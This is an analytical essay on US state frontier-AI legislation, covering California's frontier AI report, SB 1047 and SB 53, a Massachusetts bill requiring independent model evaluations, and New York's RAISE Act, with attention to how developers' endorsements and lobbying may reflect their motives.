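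## The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. He argued that the bill would hold back innovation (CalMatters, 2025), and he wanted legislators to assess the risks more fully before they tried again (SiliconANGLE, *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations*, 2025). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the work. They published a 41-page draft on 18 March 2025, took comments for three weeks and released the final version on 17 June.

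Commissioning a report let Newsom veto the bill without seeming indifferent to the risks. By June, his office was also using the report as a contrast to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering (Governor of California, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025).

### The authors and their industry ties

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the report's lead writers. Before the draft came out, 24 outside experts reviewed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. No author or reviewer listed a frontier developer as an employer.

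Some people who worked on the report had ties to the AI industry. Li used to be chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047. Li had also opposed the bill. Percy Liang, a senior adviser on the report, co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models. One objection is that people who might profit from lighter rules were advising the state on AI regulation.

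The California Report on Frontier AI Policy described itself as scholarly work that did not represent the positions of its authors' institutions. That disclaimer settles whether Stanford endorses the report, but not whether an author's investments influenced it. The report listed the authors' universities and think tanks but not their company roles, so readers had to look those up elsewhere. A better defence against suspicions of influence is that the report was hardly flattering to AI companies. The critics CalMatters interviewed objected to the draft's contents rather than to who had written it.

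Several authors also had a stake in ideas the report drew on. Bommasani and Liang had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The index supplied much of the report's evidence that developers disclose too little.

### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls its approach "trust but verify". It argues that governments should use developers' expertise, because developers know the most about their own models, but that outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. The report cites tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed doubt, and ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. It argues that independent checks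 could have given the public and policymakers better evidence, and says it is not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

The report has eight principles, which lead to advice on five subjects:

- Developers should disclose more about how they obtain data, manage risks, protect models from theft and test them before release, and the public should learn more about how people use the models. On the 2024 index, major developers averaged 47% for disclosure about risks, 32% for data sources and 15% for the effects of their models after release.
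- Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law. They should also decide whether to cover contractors.
- Independent researchers need a "safe harbour", because companies' terms of service can let them ban or sue people who look for flaws in their models.
- Developers should have to report certain harmful incidents to the government, and users should be able to. The list of reportable harms should start out short.
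- A threshold should fit the purpose of the rule. The number of employees is a poor measure, since a small company can build an influential model. The computing power used in training is easy to estimate early, but it doesn't reflect how people will use the model, so it works best as a first filter.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy interprets "evidence" broadly. It says that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could cause extensive harm. This partly answers the common criticism that "evidence-based" AI policy becomes an excuse for waiting.

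The California Report on Frontier AI Policy took no position on any bill, though legislators later drew on it for SB 53 in California and an audit bill in Massachusetts. It also did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centres.

### Praise from opposite sides

People who disagreed about what California should do praised the draft report. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, told CalMatters that it struck "a thoughtful balance". Megan Stokes of the trade association CCIA praised it for surveying existing laws, which she thought would help prevent duplicate rules. At the time, CCIA opposed a bill that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, but the final report calls for more openness about training data.

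Advocacy groups disagreed on whether the report called for the state to act or to wait. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure laws, argued in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* that it made a persuasive case for acting now. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy thought it mainly urged the state to "wait and see", which could slow bills aimed at harms already well documented. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 1047, saw "something for people on both sides".

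Each of them could find support in the draft because it recommended principles and left legislators to decide how strict to be. As with the Senate's roadmap, praise for the draft is weak evidence of which law an endorser would accept.

### The comments and the changes

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter, so industry supplied at most about half. The table lists the main criticisms beside the changes made, both as described in the report.

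| Part of the report | What respondents criticised | What the authors say they changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | Unclear terms and purpose; an incomplete account of current AI | New evidence of risks; more on federal and foreign policy |
| Lessons from other industries | AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were | More on incentives as well as penalties, and on models that companies use internally |
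| Transparency | Disclosures need a clear purpose and have costs; outside evaluators lack standards and access | More on purpose, free speech, and whistleblowers who are not employees |
| Incident reporting | No precise definitions; practical hurdles and costs | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
| Thresholds | They must adapt; respondents disagreed about computing power | Stronger criticism of relying only on training computing power; more on updating |

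The authors write that they still hold "different views on many of these critiques", and they kept the tobacco and oil cases. Some of their changes responded to advances in AI between March and June rather than to comments. In May, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and the authors added this to their evidence on the risk of weapons of mass destruction.

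Much of the new evidence came from safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published. Developers influenced the final report through these documents whether or not they sent comments, and the documents strengthened the argument for regulating them.

### Comparing the draft with the final version

Some respondents published their comments, and the clearest match between those comments and the final text concerns free speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital civil liberties group, noted that the draft discussed five concerns about mandatory disclosure: privacy, security, trade secrets, innovation and "transparency washing", meaning token disclosures that change little. CDT asked for the report to consider the First Amendment as well, because US courts can strike down laws that compel companies to speak. The final version adds freedom of expression to the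 five concerns, in a new paragraph that cites CDT's guide to the subject. Other respondents may have raised the same point, but the citation makes it likely that CDT influenced the addition.

Staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote three comments. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) state that the opinions are their own, so these are not endorsements by the institute.

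The comment on whistleblowers had little visible effect. The draft discussed risky conduct that breaks a company's own policies but no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, worried that legislators might therefore protect employees only when the company had broken its own policies. A company could then reduce its exposure by having weak policies. They suggested deleting or qualifying the reference to company policies, but the final version still describes actions that "clearly pose a risk and violate company policies".

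The final report also kept the draft's general warning that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", although several respondents had urged California not to overregulate. CalMatters quoted this line from the draft.

The table tracks ten published requests, including the two just described. Some came from the AI Alliance, the open-source group that IBM and Meta founded.

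| Request | Who asked | In the final version | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consider the First Amendment | CDT | New paragraph citing CDT's guide | Full |
| Tie disclosures to specific goals | CDT | Transparency should be "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused", but with few new details | Partial |
| Encourage developers to let outsiders test models before release | CDT | Developers should disclose how rigorous and independent such tests are | Partial |
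| Update transparency reports at regular intervals | CDT | Nothing | Absent |
| Don't limit whistleblower protection to breaches of company policy | Bullock and Arnold | Ambiguous phrase kept | Absent |
| Describe California's existing whistleblower law | Bullock and Arnold | Nothing | Absent |
| Stress the need to update thresholds | Arnold and Bernardo | Stressed, including the need to replace whole metrics | Full |
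| Add four criteria for choosing a threshold | Arnold and Bernardo | The same three criteria as in the draft | Absent |
| Discuss benefits of open models beyond transparency | AI Alliance | A brief mention of innovation, competition, privacy and science, but still under transparency | Partial |
| Share responsibility with companies that build on a model | AI Alliance | A footnote on treating companies that modify a model differently | Partial |

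Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued in detail that the report should stress updating thresholds. The final report did so, but this shows little about their influence because, according to the report's authors, "many" other respondents asked for the same thing. Arnold and Bernardo also thought computing power was the best available threshold if legislators combined it with other measures. The report's authors moved somewhat away from that view when they strengthened their criticism of computing power thresholds.

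The table may overstate the AI Alliance's success. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Alliance asked the working group to explain why California needed new AI rules when existing laws might be enough. The group thought existing powers could handle many risks, but the evidence it added to the introduction supported new rules, and it left the governance of open models for future work.

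Anthropic requested no specific changes in its public response to the draft but said it looked forward to sending further feedback.

### What nobody outside can trace

Respondents were told on the feedback form that individual replies would not be published and that no comment would be attributed to a person. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy therefore summarises comments without names and mostly without numbers, using "several" or "many" to describe how many respondents made a point. To save space, it leaves out the "significant support" for the draft's main sections, so outsiders cannot count how many companies endorsed each recommendation.

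This matters most when respondents disagreed. Some defended thresholds based on computing power, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, and the report then moved toward firmer rejection. That change would look like industry influence if most of the critics were developers who expected to fall above such a threshold, but like ordinary scientific debate if they were academics who thought computing power was a poor measure of risk.

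Confidentiality also has advantages, such as that a developer's employee could criticise the industry without risking their job. But the California Report could have let organisations choose to publish their comments on the state's website. Organisations such as the Greenlining Institute (2025), which works on behalf of communities of color, and The App Association (2025), a trade association, had to post their own comments, and those that preferred not to left no public record. Tracing influence properly requires both comments and drafts. California published its draft but not the comments, while the White House published the comments it received for the American action plan but no drafts.

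Even if outsiders could read every comment, they could trace only the changes made after March. The 24 expert reviewers had already seen the draft by then, and their advice is not public either.

### Support for rules a company already follows

Anthropic welcomed the draft in the week it came out, especially its emphasis on transparency, which it called potentially "low-cost, high-impact". It singled out disclosure of how developers protect their models from theft and how they test them for national security risks. It also said it already followed many of the recommendations by publishing a safety policy, releasing test results with each major model and having outsiders test its models. It did not mention whistleblowers, incident reporting or the disclosure of data sources.

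Anthropic may have supported the report because it wanted a sound minimum standard. No law required developers to have a safety policy or publish their tests, and Anthropic noted that some therefore didn't. CDT, which sells no AI models, also thought voluntary commitments were unstable, and cited reports that Google was releasing models faster than the safety reports meant to accompany them. Legislators also know that a practice is feasible if a company already follows it.

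On a less generous reading, Anthropic backed a rule that would cost its rivals more than itself. If the required testing and reporting cost $10 million a year, a developer that already does all of it would pay nothing extra at first, while one that does none of it would pay the full $10 million. The first developer would lose the freedom to stop, however. If there is a 20% chance in any year that it would otherwise have stopped, the rule would cost it an average of $2 million a year, a fifth of what its rival would pay.

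The rule therefore burdens a company that endorses it more if the company was likely to abandon the practice. Support for such a rule is some evidence that the company intends to keep its promises, but it doesn't show whether the company cares more about safety or about its rivals' costs.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure costs companies little because they already produce most of the information for their own use. If so, the public gains a lot for very little money. But disclosure can also cost little because it contains almost no information. CDT gave the example of a developer that reports only that a model's overall risk is "low" or "medium". It wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat the tests.

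Anthropic asked for less than that. It observed that developers were not required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and thought government could improve this in a "light-touch" way. If a law let each developer choose its own policy, one could promise to stop training a dangerous model while another promised only to hold a meeting about it, and both would comply. Publishing the policies would still let outsiders compare them and catch a company that broke its commitments.

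A company's response to a duty shows more about its motives when it does not already meet that duty. The draft report covered whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so Anthropic could have given some evidence of its motives by taking a position on either.

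## SB 53 and the Massachusetts audit bill: developers on opposite sides

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that covers whistleblowers and incident reporting. Scott Wiener wrote it as a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. In 2026, Anthropic supported a much stricter proposal in Massachusetts, which OpenAI and Google oppose.

### SB 1047 and its veto

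SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, the penalty for a model that caused death, injury or property damage could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. The first fine for a model trained with $200 million of computing could have been as much as $20 million.

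OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the 2024 predecessor to SB 53. OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic offered its support if State Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill so that the state would mostly punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. It also wanted him to drop a proposed new agency. Wiener made several of these changes in August and replaced the agency with a smaller board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill.

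In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The bill applies to models above the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about each model.

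Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Required, including the ability to shut a model down | Required, but the developer chooses its own standards |
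| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release prohibited | No prohibition |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which has the same limit. The burden on developers therefore probably mattered more to him than which models a bill covered.

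### Who took which side

Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, which in California means that they helped develop and promote it. By a July 2025 hearing, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

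OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August without naming the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal suited OpenAI, much as a duty to publish safety policies suited Anthropic. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the code, so it would have met the state's requirements without doing anything new. Meta had refused to sign the code and would have needed another way to comply.

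The final bill contains a narrower version of OpenAI's idea. The state may accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if they are at least as strict. Neither the EU code nor a private agreement with CAISI would count.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters that week. The Consumer Technology Association was on the list of opponents, and *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53* also names the investor Andreessen Horowitz as an opponent. OpenAI, Google and Meta were on neither list. Google and Meta could stay silent because their trade association,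 CCIA, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed its path to alignment with federal rules.

### Both sides quote the California report

The sponsors called the report the foundation of SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Secure AI Project and its allies matched parts of the bill to the report's recommendations on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers.

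The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet quoted the same report against the bill. The report cautioned against thresholds based on the size of a company, and the associations argued that a revenue threshold would miss small developers with powerful models. This was a fair reading of the report. Their argument also best fits the theory that large companies use regulation to raise their rivals' costs, although the associations opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden start-ups.

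Some of the letters addressed outdated versions of the bill. The sponsors praised the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered, but amendments had just removed that power. Chamber of Progress attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that was in neither the July nor the September text. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions. A group listed as a supporter may therefore have endorsed a stricter bill than the one legislators are about to vote on.

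Anthropic, too, cited the report's "trust but verify" approach. The company has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, will become its chief global affairs officer. Anyone who discounts the report because of Fei-Fei Li's start-up should also give this connection some weight, though a later job doesn't show that Cuéllar favoured Anthropic in 2025, when he was one of many authors.

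### Did the endorsement change the bill?

In July, the Assembly committee had strengthened SB 53. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the committee added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up in business. By 5 September, legislators had removed the audits and much else, changing the bill so heavily that the Assembly sent it back to the committee for a second hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

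| Provision | After the July hearing | Text of 5 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating which developers are covered | Attorney general could issue regulations | A state department only makes recommendations |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |
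| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, and both houses passed the text of 5 September, so the endorsement changed none of the wording. Anthropic could have influenced earlier drafts in private, but it doesn't seem to have asked for the amendments. The committee said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One of the three improvements Anthropic still wanted was for regulators to be able to update the rules, a power the amendments had just weakened. In July, Anthropic had also suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million for federal rules, not the bill's $500 million.

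The opponents gained more from these amendments than Anthropic, which endorsed the bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed it. Anthropic's influence was also more visible in 2024, when it withheld support from SB 1047 until Wiener amended it.

The endorsement could still have affected whether SB 53 became law. It is unlikely to have decided the Senate's final vote, which was 29 to 8 when only 21 votes were needed, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It is more likely to have influenced Newsom, who had not said publicly whether he would sign. He had vetoed SB 1047 out of concern for innovation, and now a California company that would be subject to SB 53 was telling him it could comply.

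But Newsom had other reasons to sign. He had commissioned the report that Wiener based the bill on, and legislators had already removed the bill's most demanding parts. If he was 85% likely to sign without the endorsement, the endorsement could have raised the chance by at most 15 percentage points. When he signed the law on 29 September, he praised its balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. In his statement for the Senate's analysis, Wiener relied on the report and did not mention support from any developer.

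Critics treated Anthropic's support for state laws as self-serving. In October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture and of contributing to a rush of state rules that hurt start-ups. The claim about start-ups is a weak criticism of SB 53 because of the law's revenue threshold. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic supported a law that required little of it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Its existing safety policy made that easier.

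### Massachusetts asks for a second opinion

Massachusetts legislators began with California's law. An earlier bill, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630*, repeats SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. The proposal that divided the developers goes much further. On 23 July 2026, in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), Senator Rush proposed adding three kinds of review to AI rules already in an economic development bill:

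- At least every 180 days, a large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion.
- Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its safety framework and the law's other disclosure rules.
- At least every 120 days, independent evaluators would make their own assessment of the risks. They would have access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models, and would publish their findings, including any disagreement with the developer.

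Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires only the annual audit. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and then runs a very easy test. An auditor in Illinois could report that the developer had kept its promise, while an evaluator in Massachusetts could add that the test proved almost nothing.

The developer would choose its evaluators and, unless the state found other funding, pay them. The evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, and the developer could not tie payment to the result. Like financial auditors, who work under a similar arrangement, they would still have a reason to keep the client happy. The amendment tries to reduce this problem by making evaluators disclose their funding and letting the attorney general rate them. The state could not use their findings to halt a model's development.

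The Senate passed the $575 million bill just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148–2 without the AI rules. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that six legislators began trying to reconcile the two versions on 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a joint text by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, must also agree.

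### Three developers' reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the Illinois law, according to Terms.Law (2026), so they agree that outsiders should check some of their work. They disagree about how far those checks should go and whether one state should require more than another. OpenAI's Chris Lehane favours what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard. Anthropic has been willing to support stricter laws in one state after another while Congress fails to act.

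In letters to legislators on 18 and 19 August, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to follow Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He also warned that different state rules would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI's most specific objection is that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear.

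The amendment does not require an evaluation before release, which weakens that objection. A developer could launch a model in March and have outsiders evaluate it in May. Still, evaluations would take up safety staff's time, and a developer might delay a model if it expected an embarrassing report soon after launch. OpenAI's concern about conflicting rules is easier to defend. If several states adopted different schedules and definitions, a developer could spend a lot of money documenting the same test in different ways.

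Google objects that there are no agreed standards for such tests yet, so both the results and a developer's compliance would be uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The amendment's timetable partly supports this objection. Companies that already qualify would have to hire evaluators from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications. The first evaluations could therefore take place before those standards existed. A later start date would solve much of this problem while keeping the evaluations.

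Anthropic calls the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, wrote that the bill would raise safety standards while letting innovation continue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Encode and Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, also support the bill.

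Anthropic has also campaigned for the rules. It paid for a survey of 1,264 registered voters, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), in which 75% supported a package of proposed AI rules. The interviews ended on 1 July, three weeks before Rush's amendment. The summary lists nine requirements, including incident reports and fines of up to $1 million, but none mentions independent evaluators. The poll is good evidence that voters like AI safety rules in general, but weak evidence of their views on the rule that divided the developers.

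Barry Finegold, the bill's chief Senate supporter, argued for state action at an Axios event. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo on the event's backdrop. In August, Anthropic employees gave nearly $10,000 to the House speaker and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, one of the six negotiators, according to *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (NewBostonPost, 2026). By late October, the employees' donations in the state had passed $64,000 (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). Employees can have their own reasons to give, and their donations are not the company's. But they gave to leaders of the House, which had left out the AI rules, while House negotiators were deciding whether to accept those rules.

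### Is support for a costlier rule better evidence of conviction?

Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 required. The Massachusetts bill would let outsiders inspect the company's best models several times a year and publish criticism it could not control. The fees would matter much less. Even at $5 million each, three evaluations a year would equal 0.15% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

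Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be motivated by safety or only by profit. If 90% of safety-motivated developers and 60% of profit-motivated ones would endorse SB 53, an endorsement raises the probability that the developer is motivated by safety from 50% to 60%. If 70% and 20% would support the Massachusetts rule, support raises that probability from 50% to 78%. Support for the Massachusetts rule is more informative because its higher cost deters profit-motivated developers more than safety-motivated ones.

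Support for the Massachusetts rule is weaker evidence of a safety motive if the rule is also good for business. Anthropic markets itself as careful, and might expect evaluators to criticise its rivals more harshly. If half of profit-motivated developers would support the rule for business reasons, support for it raises the probability of a safety motive only to 58%, slightly less than support for SB 53 does. Anthropic could also have wanted to repair its reputation after the hacking incidents it disclosed in July.

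Alternatively, Anthropic may have expected the rule to fail. Praising a strict proposal carries little risk if the House is likely to remove it. The company's campaign counts against this explanation, because a company that only wanted credit for its support would have little reason to pay for a poll that might help the rule pass.

Anthropic's record on audits is harder to explain. It endorsed SB 53 three days after legislators removed an audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030, and it did not list audits among the improvements it still wanted. Ten months later it supported annual audits and far more intrusive evaluations, to begin within months. It may have changed its mind as models became more dangerous, or it may have accepted a weaker bill in 2025 because it feared another veto. Either explanation is consistent with sincere support for audits, but its endorsement of SB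 53 gave observers little reason to expect it to support stronger outside checks.

OpenAI's and Google's opposition is also ambiguous. They could be trying to avoid the evaluations to protect their profits, or they could care about safety and expect unqualified evaluators to produce misleading results. OpenAI had backed the Illinois audits and later supported four AI bills in California, so it does not oppose every binding rule. Its preference for a federal system would be more convincing if it supported equally demanding federal evaluations. Google could strengthen its objection by proposing the missing test standards and accepting the Massachusetts schedule once they exist.

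## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent on lobbying and elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent much more in New York than donors gave in connection with the Massachusetts bill. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced most of the act with California's text, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the revised version. In 2026, one of the law's two sponsors ran for Congress. A super PAC whose donors included OpenAI's president spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent more than twice as much to help him.

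### How New York adopted California's text

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The bill would have required these developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar prohibition on releasing models.

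New York governors have unusual power over bills that have already passed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act and could negotiate "chapter amendments", which legislators promise to pass after the governor signs. She has used them more than any previous governor.

Governor Hochul's opening proposal was SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators won only a handful of changes to strengthen it, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which take effect on 1 January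 2027.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties apply above | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
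| Largest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences | $1 million |
| New oversight office | None | In the Department of Financial Services | None |

New York's law remains somewhat stricter than California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, disclosure of who owns a developer, penalties and regulatory oversight as the main additions. Davis Polk notes that the new office can accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident reports, an idea already in SB 53.

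Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the technology industry had lobbied against the bill before Hochul proposed her changes. Andrews attributes the changes to industry pressure in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But Hochul could have chosen California's text without that pressure, because a large state had just enacted it and companies can write one safety plan for two nearly identical laws.

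Hochul's stated reason, a lack of specificity, could justify clearer definitions, but it can't explain why the largest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, since the original figure was already specific. That change is better evidence that companies' objections mattered, although Hochul may have taken the figure from SB 53 along with everything else. In that case the industry's influence was indirect, because California's legislators had made the same cut to satisfy opponents.

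### Support that arrived after the changes

When the legislature passed the bill in June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position. He thought the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had designed it to exclude them. The AI Alliance called the bill unworkable and later paid for advertisements claiming that it would stifle job growth. In December, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project sent Hochul a letter from more than 150 parents who wanted her to sign the bill unchanged.

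After she signed, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and asked for federal legislation, according to Ha. The bill she signed was still the strict version, with the prohibition and the $10 million fine. Everyone involved knew that legislators would replace it before it took effect, so the companies were almost certainly supporting the agreed changes. Neither had endorsed the bill that the legislature passed.

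Their support in December therefore required very little of them. Hochul had already decided, and both companies had to comply with California's SB 53 from 1 January 2026. A developer that complied with SB 53 would mainly have needed to report incidents faster and deal with a new office in New York. An endorsement in September, when Hochul could still have signed the original bill, would have been much stronger evidence of what either company was willing to accept.

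### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the RAISE Act, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, named Bores as its first target. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, the super PAC's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. By June it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races.

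Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from writing AI bills, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. A super PAC can have this effect without winning an election. Suppose a state legislator who hopes to reach Congress thinks that sponsoring an AI bill has a 10% chance of provoking an $8 million campaign against her. She may sponsor a housing bill instead, even though the super PAC has spent nothing against her.

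The rival side was also well funded. Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, funds a network of super PACs. In March 2026, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million against Bores and that a group on the other side had spent $602,208 supporting him. A poll from Public First Action had him at 20%, one point ahead of another state assemblymember, Micah Lasher. The poll deserved some scepticism because the group wanted Bores to look strong.

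Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%. By then Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million, and groups with ties to Anthropic had spent $19.26 million for Bores, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

Bores lost even though his side had more AI money, so the larger budget doesn't seem to explain the result. But a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help Lasher, bringing total spending for Lasher or against Bores to about $18 million, nearly equal to what Bores's supporters spent. Nadler had also chosen Lasher as his successor, so Lasher might have won without Leading the Future.

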